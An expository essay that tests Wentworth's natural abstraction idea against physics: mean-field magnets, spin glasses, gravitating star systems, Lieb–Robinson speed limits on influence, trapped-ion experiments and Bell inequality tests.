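If g is at most 1, the only solution is zero. If g is greater than 1, which means the temperature is below the critical value J/k, there are two stable solutions, one positive and one negative. At g = 1.5 they are ±0.86, and each spin agrees with the sign of x with probability 0.93.

A single spin then leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the sign. But if a magnet of 1,000 spins is grouped into two halves, the chance that the majority of one half points the wrong way is about 10⁻⁵⁰, so either half reveals the sign almost perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds grow with the number of separate observables, so they recommend grouping the rolls of a die too.

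The sign also nearly mediates between the two halves. Given the sign, they still share about 0.045 bits of information, because x fluctuates slightly around 0.86 or −0.86. The sign is therefore a good approximate natural latent in a system where every variable interacts with every other.

Above the critical temperature, by contrast, x cannot be recovered from either half. At g = 0.5, x fluctuates around zero, and the random variation within each half is about as large as the effect of x. The majority in one half matches the sign of x only about 70% of the time, and the two majorities agree about 61% of the time.

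Wilms, Vidal and colleagues (2011), in *Finite-temperature mutual information in a simple phase transition*, calculated how much the two parts share in a large magnet. For equal halves above the critical temperature, their formula becomes

I = log₂ [ (2 − g) / (2√(1 − g)) ] bits

This is 0.085 bits at g = 0.5, however many spins there are. There is hardly anything for a concept to explain, so a constant serves as an approximate natural latent with that small error. The correlation between two individual spins is smaller still, about 1/N at this temperature. But *Local Semicircle Law for Curie-Weiss Type Ensembles* (2019) notes that below the critical temperature, correlations don't vanish as the magnet grows.

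Exactly at the critical temperature, the information shared between the halves grows without limit, but only as ¼ log₂ N, which is about 20 bits for 10²⁴ spins. The average spin typically varies over a range of about N^(−1/4), and each half determines it to within about N^(−1/2), so the shared information specifies which of roughly N^(1/4) distinguishable values the average takes.

Wilms and colleagues also applied a transverse magnetic field, which makes the model quantum mechanical. In calculations with up to 1,024 spins, they again found evidence that the shared information stays finite except at the transition. (Brandão and Harrow have proved a much more general mean-field theorem for quantum systems in which each particle has many partners.)

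### Why the rank of the couplings matters

The Curie–Weiss magnet has about N²/2 interactions but only one mediator because all its couplings come from a single squared sum. More generally, one can write the couplings as a matrix Jᵢⱼ. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number K of weighted sums that can reproduce the energy:

E = −½ · (λ₁W₁² + λ₂W₂² + … + λ_K W_K²)

Each W is a weighted sum of the spins, and each λ is the strength of its contribution. If every λ is positive, one can apply the Hubbard–Stratonovich identity to each square. This gives K mediators, x₁ to x_K, and the spins are independent once the values of all K are fixed. So a million spins with couplings of rank three need three mediators, even if all 500 billion pairs interact.

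*Limit Theorems for Multi-Group Curie-Weiss Models via the Method of Moments* (2021) gives an example with several groups of spins and a separate coupling strength for each pair of groups. The multidimensional identity introduces one variable per group if the matrix of coupling strengths is positive definite.

If some λ is negative, the corresponding x would have to be imaginary, and the integrand would no longer be a probability. *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* (2022) therefore uses the identity for large positive eigenvalues (which are the λ's when the sums are chosen suitably) and a different method for negative ones. The couplings in that paper need only be approximately low-rank. Once the mediators for the large positive eigenvalues are known, the remaining Ising model has weak couplings.

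Even with negative λ's, a region has a small summary. Each W is the sum of a part from region A and a part from everything else, B. The only energy terms that link A and B are products of these parts, so A affects B only through its own K weighted sums. These K numbers satisfy the definition of a summary exactly. However, they may not be recoverable from B, so they need not form a natural latent.

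The Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, shows what happens as the rank increases. Every pair of neurons is connected, and the strength of each connection is a sum of contributions from P stored patterns. Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues (2011), in *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, show that this network has the same probabilities as one in which the neurons connect only to P hidden units. Given the values of the hidden units, the neurons are independent.

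In simulations of 1,000 neurons, each run started from one of the stored patterns. With little noise, the network could hold the pattern until about 140 were stored, as theory predicts. With moderate noise, the limit was about 60. Beyond such limits, the interference between patterns becomes too strong. The hidden units still mediate the interactions between neurons exactly, but when there are nearly as many hidden units as neurons, they no longer summarize much.

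### A dense system with no small summary

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is a standard model of a spin glass, a magnet whose couplings have random signs, so that no arrangement of the spins can satisfy them all. Every pair of spins interacts, and for N spins each coupling Jᵢⱼ is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation J/√N. The coupling matrix has almost full rank, and no small set of its eigenvalues dominates.

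At high temperature, one can estimate the information that the two halves share by adding up the contributions of individual pairs. A weakly coupled pair shares about ½(Jᵢⱼ/kT)² nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. About N²/4 pairs have one spin in each half, and the average of Jᵢⱼ² is J²/N, so the total is

I ≈ N(J/kT)² / 8 nats

This agrees with the high-temperature formula in *The classical mutual information in mean-field spin glass models* (Alba, Inglis and Pollet, 2015). At five times the temperature at which the glass forms, two halves of a spin glass of a million spins share about 7,200 bits. Two halves of a Curie–Weiss magnet with the same J/kT share 0.009 bits. Each coupling in that magnet is J/N, so as N grows, the information per pair falls as fast as the number of pairs rises.

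A summary that kept all 7,200 bits would have to be at least 7,200 bits long. A few well-chosen numbers would not capture most of this information either. In a Gaussian approximation, which is reasonable at this temperature, the best single weighted sum of the spins in one half carries about 0.06 bits of information on the other half, and carrying half the total takes about 90,000 such sums.

Alba and colleagues mostly calculated and simulated a related quantity, the Rényi-2 mutual information. It can't be used to show the contrast between the two systems, because it grows in proportion to N in the Curie–Weiss magnet too. They found that in the glass, the amount per spin is greatest near the transition temperature and falls towards zero at very high and very low temperatures. In the limit of zero temperature, only the lowest-energy arrangement and its mirror image remain, so the halves share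 just one bit for an observer who knows every coupling and can work out the arrangement.

The spin glass therefore shows that small summaries can fail to exist even when every interaction is weak. Small summaries do exist for the Curie–Weiss magnet, whose graph is equally dense, so sparsity alone can't account for the difference.

### Wentworth's experiment with random networks

In 2021, Wentworth tested low-dimensional summaries numerically in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. He scattered 50,000 nodes over a plane and joined neighbours with arrows. Each node's value was a randomly weighted sum of the values of the nodes pointing to it, plus Gaussian noise. For variables like these, the number of values needed to summarise the information in one region about another equals the rank of the covariance matrix between the two regions.

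He then picked three well-separated neighbourhoods of around 110 nodes and computed the strengths, or singular values, of the independent patterns of covariation between pairs of them. For the first pair, the four largest were about 600,000, 120, 0.2 and 0.001. Allowing for rounding errors, he concluded that at most seven were really nonzero, and probably about three. A different pair gave nearly the same count. The first neighbourhood's two strongest summary variables were almost identical whichever distant neighbourhood he paired it with, with correlations of about 0.996.

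In such a network, a neighbourhood's boundary is always a sufficient summary of it, so Wentworth checked whether the summary he had found was just the boundary. As he enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of boundary nodes grew, but the number of summary variables stayed about the same.

Wentworth also tried Erdős–Rényi random graphs, which join nodes without regard to position. The longest path between any two nodes grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes, so almost no nodes are far apart. He didn't expect these networks to abstract well, but a neighbourhood needed only about 10 to 12 summary variables. The variables matched less reliably between distant neighbourhoods. Short paths seem to have weakened both the compression and the agreement between observers.

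The exact counts deserve some caution. Wentworth judged each singular value relative to the largest one, and that comparison depends on how much the individual nodes vary, so a strong correlation between nodes with small variances could be mistaken for rounding error. He also set the average weight strength at the boundary between two easy cases, which he expected to be the hardest setting. With weaker weights, noise erases everything over a distance, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominates the whole network.

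A reply below the post, apparently by Wentworth, calls sparsity "one of the main ingredients necessary" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because its random graphs were still sparse despite having short paths. The Curie–Weiss calculation does test it, and shows that low-rank couplings can replace sparsity as a reason to expect small summaries, though sparsity may still be the more common reason in practice.

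### Stars in a shared gravitational field

Gravity is the most important natural example of a force that acts between every pair of objects. A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars has about 5 × 10²¹ pairs, but astronomers can predict a star's orbit quite well from the smooth average field of all the others. This mean-field description becomes exact as the number of stars increases while their total mass stays fixed, which physicists call the Vlasov, or collisionless, limit.

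Let f be the mass per unit volume of position and velocity. In the Vlasov limit it obeys

∂f/∂t + v · ∇f − ∇φ · ∂f/∂v = 0

∇²φ = 4πG · ∫ f d³v

The first equation describes how stars move in the gravitational potential φ. The second gives φ in terms of the stars' average density. Stars that start out independent stay independent once φ is known, so φ plays the same role as x in the magnet. But φ is a function of position and time, so describing it can take far more than one number. For a perfectly spherical galaxy, it takes a curve of the mass within each radius.

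Real stars are separate objects, and close passes deflect them from these smooth orbits. A textbook estimate shows how slowly this happens. A star that passes another of mass m at distance b with speed v receives a sideways kick of about 2Gm/bv. The kicks point in random directions, so their squares add up. For one crossing of a galaxy of radius R, with v² ≈ GNm/R, the total is

(Δv/v)² ≈ 8 ln N / N

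The deflections therefore become as large as the star's velocity after about N/(8 ln N) crossings, a period called the relaxation time. For 10¹¹ stars, this is about 5 × 10⁸ crossings, and the velocity changes by only about 0.005% during each one. At 100 million years per crossing, relaxation would take over three million times the age of the universe.

For a dense cluster of 100,000 stars, the same formula gives about 1,100 crossings. If each takes a million years, encounters reshape the cluster within about a billion years, and the smooth field is no longer enough to predict its evolution.

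### Where ordinary thermodynamics fails

Summarizing a gas with a few variables relies on thermodynamics, much of which assumes that the energy of a system is the sum of the energies of its parts. When you divide a litre of air in two, the interaction energy between the halves is negligible. Campa and colleagues define an interaction as long-range if its potential falls off as 1/r^α, with α no greater than the number of spatial dimensions. Gravity meets this definition, with α = 1 in three dimensions. At uniform density, total gravitational energy grows as the 5/3 power of the volume, so doubling the volume multiplies the energy by about 3.2.

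The Curie–Weiss magnet shows that the 1/N factor doesn't solve this problem. If all the spins in one half point up and all those in the other half point down, M and the total energy are both zero. But each half on its own has a negative energy proportional to N. The interaction between the halves makes up the difference, so it doesn't become negligible however large the magnet is.

Gravitating systems can also have a negative heat capacity. By the virial theorem, the average kinetic energy K and potential energy U of a bound, steady cluster satisfy 2K + U = 0, so its total energy is E = K + U = −K. A cluster that loses energy must therefore contract, and its stars must speed up. Since temperature measures average kinetic energy, the cluster gets hotter as it loses energy.

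The Gibbs distribution can't describe this behaviour. It applies to a system in contact with a large heat bath at fixed temperature, and it implies that the heat capacity is proportional to the variance of the energy, so the heat capacity can't be negative. If a cluster with negative heat capacity touched such a bath and lost a little energy, it would heat up and lose more. An isolated cluster has a fixed energy, and physicists describe it with the microcanonical distribution, which gives equal probability to all states with that energy.

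For ordinary materials, the descriptions of a system in a heat bath and of an isolated system, called ensembles, agree in the limit of large size. With long-range forces, they can disagree even in that limit. Campa and colleagues analyze a variant of the Curie–Weiss magnet in which spins can also be zero. For some settings of the model, the magnet in a heat bath has an abrupt transition that skips a range of energies, although an isolated magnet can remain stable at any energy in that range. The temperature at which the transition changes from gradual to abrupt is 0.333 J/k with a heat bath and 0.330 J/k in isolation, a small difference that doesn't disappear as the magnet grows.

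In an ordinary gas with a fixed volume and number of molecules, energy and temperature determine each other, so observers can use either as a summary. In systems where everything interacts with everything, energy still determines temperature, but one temperature can correspond to several energies, so an observer who records only the temperature may discard information that matters.

The usual derivation of the Gibbs distribution also fails for long-range systems, because it divides a system into a small part and a large remainder and adds their energies. Campa and colleagues report disagreement about whether to use the distribution for these systems at all. We therefore can't assume that the equivalence between local energies and screening off, which holds for Gibbs distributions, also holds in a star cluster.

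Many long-range systems don't reach equilibrium within any reasonable time. Campa and colleagues describe quasi-stationary states, which change very slowly and last longer as the number of particles increases. These states can depend strongly on how the system started, so two isolated clusters with the same mass and energy may settle into different shapes and stay that way. By contrast, two boxes of gas with the same energy, volume and number of molecules soon become indistinguishable on a large scale.

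The Vlasov equation explains this memory because it keeps f constant along each orbit, so the amount of position–velocity space with any given value of f is conserved. The British astronomer Donald Lynden-Bell proposed predicting the final state by maximising a form of entropy while keeping all these amounts fixed. According to Campa and colleagues, his method accounts for some features of quasi-stationary states. The prediction can require a whole curve describing the starting state, giving the amount of space at each value of f, whereas a gas would need only a few numbers.

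## Limits on how fast influence spreads

In mean-field models, magnets and star clusters respond to every force instantly, but real influences take time to arrive. Wentworth bases the locality premise on this fact, so the argument depends on how much a speed limit guarantees.

### Light cones

If two lamps 300 kilometres apart flash within less than a millisecond of each other, neither flash can have caused the other, because light needs a millisecond to cover the distance. An event can influence a later one only if the distance Δr and the time Δt between them satisfy

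Δr ≤ c · Δt

An event's future light cone contains every event that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. Two events are spacelike separated if each lies outside the other's cone. Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023), in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics*, explain how the light-speed limit keeps causes before their effects. All observers agree on which of two events came first if light could travel from one to the other with time to spare. Observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of spacelike separated events.

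Quantum theory represents measurements and disturbances by operators. Since observers can disagree about the order of spacelike separated operations, predictions must not depend on that order. Relativistic quantum theory therefore requires the operators A and B for such operations to commute:

[A, B] = AB − BA = 0

This is the usual quantum definition of locality, which gravitational dressing makes only approximate.

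The commutator of two operators, [A, B], limits how much applying one can change a measurement of the other. Suppose someone disturbs a distant place with an operation V, and someone here later measures A(t) at time t. The disturbance changes the average result by the average of V⁻¹[A(t), V], whose size can't exceed ‖[A(t), V]‖, the commutator's largest possible size in any state.

### A speed limit without relativity

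Most influences travel far more slowly than light. Sound moves through air at about a millionth of the speed of light, and Chen and colleagues estimate that information in solids typically travels at between a thousandth and a hundredth of the speed of light.

In 1972 Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved that such limits arise even in models that contain no speed of light at all. Their models consist of quantum spins on a lattice, each interacting only with spins nearby. For operators A and B that start a distance L apart, the Lieb–Robinson bound has the form

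‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ C · e^(μ(vt − L))

where C, μ and v are positive constants. The bound is tiny while L is much larger than vt, so influence stays almost entirely within a cone that widens at speed v, the Lieb–Robinson velocity.

The word "almost" is necessary because a measurement at one site in such models generally depends on every site in the lattice after any length of time, however short (Sims 2010, *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems*). The textbook equation for heat flow has the same feature.

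The proof works by counting paths. Take a chain in which each pair of neighbours has a coupling of strength at most h, in units where Planck's constant divided by 2π is 1. A disturbance at site 0 must cross at least r couplings to reach site r. Expanding the motion in powers of t and adding up the sizes of all the terms doesn't work, because the disturbance acts on more sites at each order and the sum diverges. Instead, Chen and colleagues follow the commutator with an operator at site r. Over a short interval, only couplings that touch site r can make this commutator larger, and the rest of the motion rotates it without changing its size. Repeating the argument from coupling to coupling gives a sum over paths between the two sites, and then

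½‖[A₀(t), Bᵣ]‖ ≤ 1.16 · (4ht)^r / r!

For operators of unit size, the left side is at most 1. Since r! exceeds (r/e)^r, the right side is less than 1.16 · (4eht/r)^r, which falls rapidly toward zero once r is well above 4eht. The velocity is therefore 4eh, or about 11h sites per unit of time.

At time t = 5/h, for example, the cone reaches 54 sites. The bound on influence is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 60 sites, 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 80 and 2 × 10⁻²⁸ at 100. Influence can also spread more slowly than the bound allows. For a single particle hopping along a chain, the same kind of counting gives a speed limit of 2eh, but the fastest waves travel at 2h.

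Sims also explains that, because the commutator is small, one can predict the result of the measurement at time t by replacing it with another that involves only sites within about vt of the original, with an error no larger than the leakage. Nested blankets therefore exist to an excellent approximation in these models, provided that each is thick enough in space and time to capture nearly all the influence that passes through it.

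### Forces that weaken as a power of distance

Many forces have no sharp cutoff. If the coupling between two spins falls as 1/r^α, every spin interacts directly with every other, and the speed limit depends on α and on the number of spatial dimensions d. Tran, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The Lieb-Robinson light cone for power-law interactions*, completed a classification that had taken more than fifteen years. Leaving out constants and tiny corrections to the exponents, the least time in which influence can travel a distance r is

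- r, if α > 2d + 1
- r^(α − 2d), if 2d < α ≤ 2d + 1
- log r, if d < α ≤ 2d

In the first case, the cone is linear, as it is when spins interact only with their neighbours. In the second, the front accelerates, and its distance grows as t^(1/(α − 2d)). The third bound is much weaker, since it allows influence to travel a million sites in only six times as long as it takes to travel ten.

In a rough calculation, the 2d comes from counting pairs of spins. Two cubes of side r, about r apart, each contain around r^d spins, so there are about r^(2d) pairs between them. If every pair contributes a coupling of 1/r^α in the same direction, the combined strength is r^(2d − α), and the cubes affect each other after a time of about r^(α − 2d). Passing a signal from neighbour to neighbour takes a time proportional to r, which is shorter when α is greater than 2d + 1.

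The contributions add up only if each cube first enters a superposition of "all spins up" and "all spins down", called a GHZ state. The limits therefore describe a worst case that takes careful engineering to produce. However, *Time Independence Does Not Limit Information Flow* (2025) shows that the couplings need not change over time to reach the corresponding limits for free particles.

The leakage outside the cone is also larger than for short-range forces. At a fixed time it falls as 1/r^(α − d), the same rate as the total coupling between one spin and everything beyond distance r, and no proof could establish a larger exponent.

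When α is less than d, the total coupling on each spin grows with the system's size, so the minimum time can shrink as the system grows. In the extreme case, α = 0, all N spins interact equally. *Fast GHZ encoding with 1-o(1) fidelity* (Shou, 2026) proves that information can then spread through the whole system in a time of order log N / N, which matches the known lower limit. A million spins would take about 1/500 as long as a thousand. This speed comes partly from the growth of the total coupling on each spin with N. Dividing the couplings by N, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet, makes the time of order log N.

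Shou, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Frobenius light cones for power-law systems in any dimension*, study the average case. They measure the typical size of the commutator over all states instead of its maximum, and prove that the cone is linear whenever α > d + 1. In three dimensions the common forces compare as follows, where L is the width of the whole system:

| Force | α | Least time to travel r, worst case | Least time to travel r, average case |
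|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb force between charges | 1 | No limit that holds at every system size | About 1/√L, which shrinks as the system grows |
| Force between dipoles | 3 | None from the logarithmic bound, which requires α > 3 | At least about log r / log log r |
| Van der Waals force between neutral atoms | 6 | About log r | About r |

In the worst case, none of these forces has a guaranteed linear cone. The average case seems more relevant to natural abstraction, because rocks and chairs aren't found in GHZ states. But the average weights every possible state equally, so it may not describe cold matter well. In salt water, charge screening gives the effective force between dissolved charges a short range, so the problem is smaller there than the Coulomb row suggests.

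Bosons pose another difficulty because they can share a site in unlimited numbers, and a crowded site can interact more strongly. Rubiliani, Shang and Kuwahara (2026) analyse this case in *Lieb-Robinson Light Cones in Long-Range Bosonic Systems*, assuming a low initial density, without which no speed limit exists. In two dimensions, with α = 4.8 and an interaction that grows as the fourth power of the number of particles, the fastest front advances as t^6.25, compared with t^1.25 for ordinary spins with the same α.

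Speed limits on large-scale movement hold under weaker conditions than speed limits on individual particles. In *On the microscopic propagation speed of long-range quantum many-body systems*, Lemm, Rubiliani and Zhang (2023) consider bosons that hop between sites a distance r apart at a rate that falls as 1/r^α. They prove a speed limit for individual bosons when α > 2d + 1, where d is the number of spatial dimensions. They note that α > d + 1 is enough to limit how fast a sizeable fraction of all the particles can move. In three dimensions, α must therefore exceed 7 for the first limit and 4 for the second.

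### Why instantaneous forces don't break relativity

A front that accelerates without limit would eventually overtake light. The power-law models allow this because they treat each coupling as instantaneous. In reality, fields carry these forces with a delay. The models are accurate only when the delay is much shorter than the time the couplings take to have an effect.

A chain of trapped ions usually meets this condition easily. Light crosses a chain a few hundredths of a millimetre long in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the spins take a sizeable fraction of a millisecond to influence one another. Sound-like vibrations of the ions carry the effective force between the spins, and the speed of these vibrations sets a stricter limit than the speed of light.

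If a model predicts that a signal travels faster than whatever carries its force, the model needs to include that carrier. The broken light cones therefore come from describing only the spins or particles, and don't show that influence in the underlying world jumps across space.

### Two experiments with trapped ions

In 2014 two groups tested how influence spreads when couplings are long-range. Richerme, Gong and colleagues (2014), in *Non-local propagation of correlations in quantum systems with long-range interactions*, used a row of 11 ytterbium ions, with two internal states of each ion serving as a spin. Lasers pushed each ion with a force that depended on its spin, and the ions' shared vibrations produced couplings between the spins that fell roughly as 1/r^α, where r is the distance between ions. The group could change α by adjusting the trap and lasers.

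Every run began with all the spins pointing down and uncorrelated. The group switched on the couplings along the whole chain, waited, and photographed the final state of each ion, repeating this 4,000 times for each waiting time. They found the time t that a correlation of fixed size took to appear at each distance r and fitted the results to r ∝ t^β, where β = 1 corresponds to a linear cone.

The group tried two kinds of coupling. In their Ising model, two ions can become correlated only directly or through one other ion. In their XY model, influence can also pass through many ions in turn.

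| α | β in the Ising model | β in the XY model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
| 0.83 | 1.55 ± 0.07 | 2.8 ± 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 1.57 ± 0.07 | 2.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1.19 | 0.97 ± 0.17 | 1.67 ± 0.08 |

Correlations accelerated in every case except the shortest-range Ising chain. In the three other Ising chains, they also exceeded the Lieb–Robinson velocity for a chain with neighbour couplings of the same strength. No theory at the time predicted the accelerating XY front at α = 1.19, but the later classification allows it, because a linear light cone in one dimension is guaranteed only for α above 3. However, ten distances are few for fitting a power law, and Richerme and colleagues caution that the XY front may not follow a power law in longer chains.

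In *Observation of entanglement propagation in a quantum many-body system* (2014), Jurcevic, Lanyon and colleagues flipped only the middle spin in a row of 15 calcium ions and watched the disturbance spread. The coupling between spins weakened with distance r roughly as 1/r^α. At α ≈ 1.41, the front of the disturbance stayed close to the cone predicted from neighbour couplings alone. At α ≈ 0.75, the signal clearly arrived before that cone, and distant spins began to respond almost at once.

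Influence can spread far less than the limit allows. *Interplay of Confinement and Localization in a Programmable Rydberg Atom Chain* (2025) reports an experiment with 35 atoms. Freely moving boundaries between ordered stretches of the chain should carry correlations outward in a clear light cone, but noise limited them to short distances. An additional field held the boundaries together and suppressed the spread further.

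### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem of 2023 also involves a cone, but it concerns probability distributions, and its "time" counts steps of Gibbs sampling, not physical time. For any interaction graph, the sampling starts from a state X₀ drawn from the graph's distribution. Each step selects some variables that aren't neighbours of one another and redraws each at random, using its probabilities given the current values of its neighbours. The other variables stay the same. The state after T steps is X_T. Gibbs sampling keeps the overall distribution the same, so X_T is as typical a state as X₀.

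In an Ising chain at J/kT = 1, one could redraw the even-numbered spins, then the odd-numbered ones, and repeat. A redrawn spin has a 98% chance of pointing up if both its neighbours point up, and a 50% chance if they point in opposite directions.

By the theorem, any sets of variables in X_T that are at least 2T edges apart are independent given X₀. A random choice can affect only the neighbouring variables at the next step, and their neighbours at the step after that. After T steps, each variable therefore depends only on X₀ and on random choices less than T edges away. Two variables 2T edges apart share no random choices, so only X₀ can correlate them. In the Ising chain, for example, X₀ accounts for all the correlation between spins ten places apart after five steps.

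X₀ is therefore an exact mediator at a finite distance. This surprised Wentworth, who had expected only an approximate result. The theorem avoids the infinite chains that Soares objected to, but it still requires a sparse graph. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, every spin is one edge from every other, so no two spins are far enough apart for even a single step.

T is the number of sampling steps, and distance is the number of edges in the graph. The limit of one edge per step comes from the sampler, so it would be the same if light were infinitely fast. A graph can include variables from different physical times, which the sampler redraws without regard to their order in time.

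One reader objected that the theorem only allows discarding information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that the sampler also wipes out much of the information in X₀. That information could have mattered, but noise almost always destroys it, and this is the detail he wants abstraction to leave out. The reader then asked why the theorem was needed, since the sampling alone explains the loss of information.

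The theorem identifies a mediator, X₀, but X₀ has as many variables as the system. The sampling noise gives a reason to hope that a much smaller mediator would do. Wentworth proposes keeping only the probabilities that X₀ gives to each possible X_T, and he lists finding good approximations and efficient representations of these probabilities as open problems.

### What a speed limit leaves open

Two places can share information even if neither has had time to influence the other. If a radio station halfway between two towns broadcasts the result of a coin flip, both towns receive it at the same moment and have one bit of mutual information. They share this bit because the broadcast is in both towns' past light cones.

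Jurcevic and colleagues measured how entanglement spreads through a chain of seven ions. After they flipped the middle spin, its two neighbours became entangled first, then the next pair outward, and finally the two end ions. The end ions were six places apart, but the disturbance had travelled only three places in each direction. So if influence can travel no faster than v, two initially uncorrelated places a distance L apart can become correlated after a time of about L/2v. If they share an earlier history, they may be correlated from the start.

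A limit on how fast influence spreads does not make summaries small. It excludes only what lies outside an event's past light cone. For an event one second from now, anything currently within 300,000 kilometres, most of the way to the Moon, could matter.

The Lightcone Theorem has the same limitation. If the players in the party game pass on a million-bit message without error, then every time the sampler redraws a player's message, it returns the same one, because the player's neighbours determine what that player heard. The mediator therefore still contains all million bits, however many steps the sampler takes.

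## Bell's theorem and the failure of classical common causes

If you know what a radio station broadcast to two towns, one town's record of the broadcast tells you nothing more about the other's. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this pattern in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Reichenbach's principle is that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other.

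The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes one of Reichenbach's examples. Two actors in a theatre troupe usually eat together, and on one night in ten their food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears once you know whether the food was tainted.

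Wentworth's argument relies on the same pattern. In a causal graph with local arrows, two events that light cannot connect can be correlated only through their shared past, and conditioning on a full enough description of that past makes them independent. In 1964 John Bell proved that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that break this rule. They arise between entangled systems, whose joint state is not a mixture of separate states for each system.

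### Deriving the CHSH inequality

Suppose a source sends one particle to a station on the left and another to a station on the right. The left station chooses a setting a, which is 0 or 1, and its measurement gives an outcome x of +1 or −1. The right station likewise chooses b and gets y. Each measurement finishes before a light signal could carry the other station's setting to it.

Let λ stand for everything in the shared past that might affect the outcomes. It can be as complicated as you like, and the outcomes can still be partly random once λ is fixed. The derivation needs two assumptions. Local causality means that each outcome depends only on λ and the setting at its own station:

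P(x, y | a, b, λ) = P(x | a, λ) · P(y | b, λ)

Measurement independence means that the settings have nothing to do with λ:

P(λ | a, b) = P(λ)

Write Xₐ for the average of x when the left setting is a and λ is fixed, and Y_b for the average of y when the right setting is b. Both lie between −1 and 1. The average of the product xy at settings a and b is then

E(a, b) = sum over λ of P(λ) · Xₐ · Y_b

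Now add three of these averages and subtract the fourth:

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

= sum over λ of P(λ) · [X₀(Y₀ + Y₁) + X₁(Y₀ − Y₁)]

The absolute value of the bracket is at most |Y₀ + Y₁| + |Y₀ − Y₁|, which is twice the larger of |Y₀| and |Y₁| and so at most 2. Therefore S lies between −2 and 2. This is the CHSH inequality, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. The derivation assumes measurement independence by using the same P(λ) in all four averages.

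Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026), in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, express the assumptions as a directed causal graph of the kind Wentworth uses. They show that for any such graph, one can define four variables, x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁, for the outcomes that each setting would produce. These variables have a single joint distribution, and the settings only select which two we observe. In every trial either y₀ + y₁ or y₀ − y₁ is zero, so x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁) is 2 or −2, and its average must lie between −2 and 2.

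### The quantum value

The spin of an electron can be measured along any direction, always with the result +1 or −1. Take two spins in the entangled state

(|↑↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩) / √2

and measure both in a plane that contains the vertical. If the left result is +1 along some direction, quantum mechanics gives the same predictions for the right spin as if someone had prepared it pointing that way. A measurement at an angle θ to that direction then gives +1 with probability cos²(θ/2), so the average of xy is cos²(θ/2) − sin²(θ/2) = cos θ.

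A classical common cause can explain the outcomes for some choices of directions. If both stations choose between vertical and horizontal, their outcomes always agree when they measure along the same direction and are independent when they measure along different ones. A classical source could produce this pattern by giving both particles the results of the same two coin flips, one for each direction.

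The trouble comes when the right station's directions lie between the left station's. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, use 0° and 90° on the left and the two diagonals on the right, here 45° and −45°. Three of the four pairs of directions are 45° apart, and the outcomes agree with probability 0.85. The pair 90° and −45° is 135° apart, and the outcomes disagree with probability 0.85. So three averages are 0.71, the fourth is −0.71, and

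S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

With a classical common cause, the stations could get the desired agreement or disagreement in at most 75% of trials, averaged over the four pairs of settings.

The commutators that measure how fast influence spreads also show why quantum mechanics stops at 2√2. Let A₀ and A₁ be the operators for the left station's measurements and B₀ and B₁ those for the right's. Each squares to 1, and the A's commute with the B's because the stations are apart. Multiplying out the operator version of S gives

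S² = 4 − [A₀, A₁][B₀, B₁]

Each commutator on the right has size at most 2, so S² is at most 8 and S is at most 2√2. If the two possible measurements at either station commute, the last term vanishes and S can't exceed 2. Violating the inequality therefore requires incompatible measurements at both stations, but the operators at one station can still commute with those at the other.

### Testing the inequality

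Experimenters had measured violations of Bell inequalities since the 1970s, but each experiment left a loophole. If the stations are too close or too slow, an ordinary signal could carry one station's setting to the other. If the detectors miss too many particles, the ones they catch may be unrepresentative. Something might also influence both the particles and the settings.

The distance needed to rule out signalling between two measurements depends on how long each measurement takes. The 2013 review *Bell nonlocality* put it at 300 metres for atoms, when the longest experiment with atoms spanned 20 metres. In 2015 three groups each closed the signalling and detection loopholes in a single experiment, and each also used fast random devices to generate its measurement settings.

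In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) entangled single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart in Delft. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the photons met at a third laboratory between the two, where a particular pattern of detections showed that the electrons had become entangled. This happened about six times in every billion attempts, so 245 trials took 220 hours. Each setting had to be chosen and each measurement finished within 4.27 microseconds, before light could travel from one diamond to the other. The experiment gave S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A local theory would produce a violation that large with probability at most 0.039, even if the devices' behaviour could depend on earlier trials. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (Hensen, Kalb and colleagues,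 2016) reports a second run, which gave S = 2.35 ± 0.18.

The other two groups used photons, which are much quicker to produce but easier to lose. They tested a related inequality that counts missed photons as outcomes. Suppose λ fixes whether each detector would click at each setting, and that both would click at the settings a₁ and b₁. Then the right detector would stay silent at b₂, or the left would stay silent at a₂, or both would click at a₂ and b₂. So

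P(both click | a₁, b₁) ≤ P(only left clicks | a₁, b₂) + P(only right clicks | a₂, b₁) + P(both click | a₂, b₂)

Entangled photons can violate this inequality if the stations detect more than two-thirds of them. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, detected about 77% at stations 58 metres apart under the Hofburg castle in Vienna. The left side exceeded the right by 7.27 × 10⁻⁶. The difference is tiny because the source produced about 3,500 photon pairs from a million laser pulses each second, so most trials had no photons to detect. But the experiment ran for nearly an hour, and a local theory would produce such a result with a probability of at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹.

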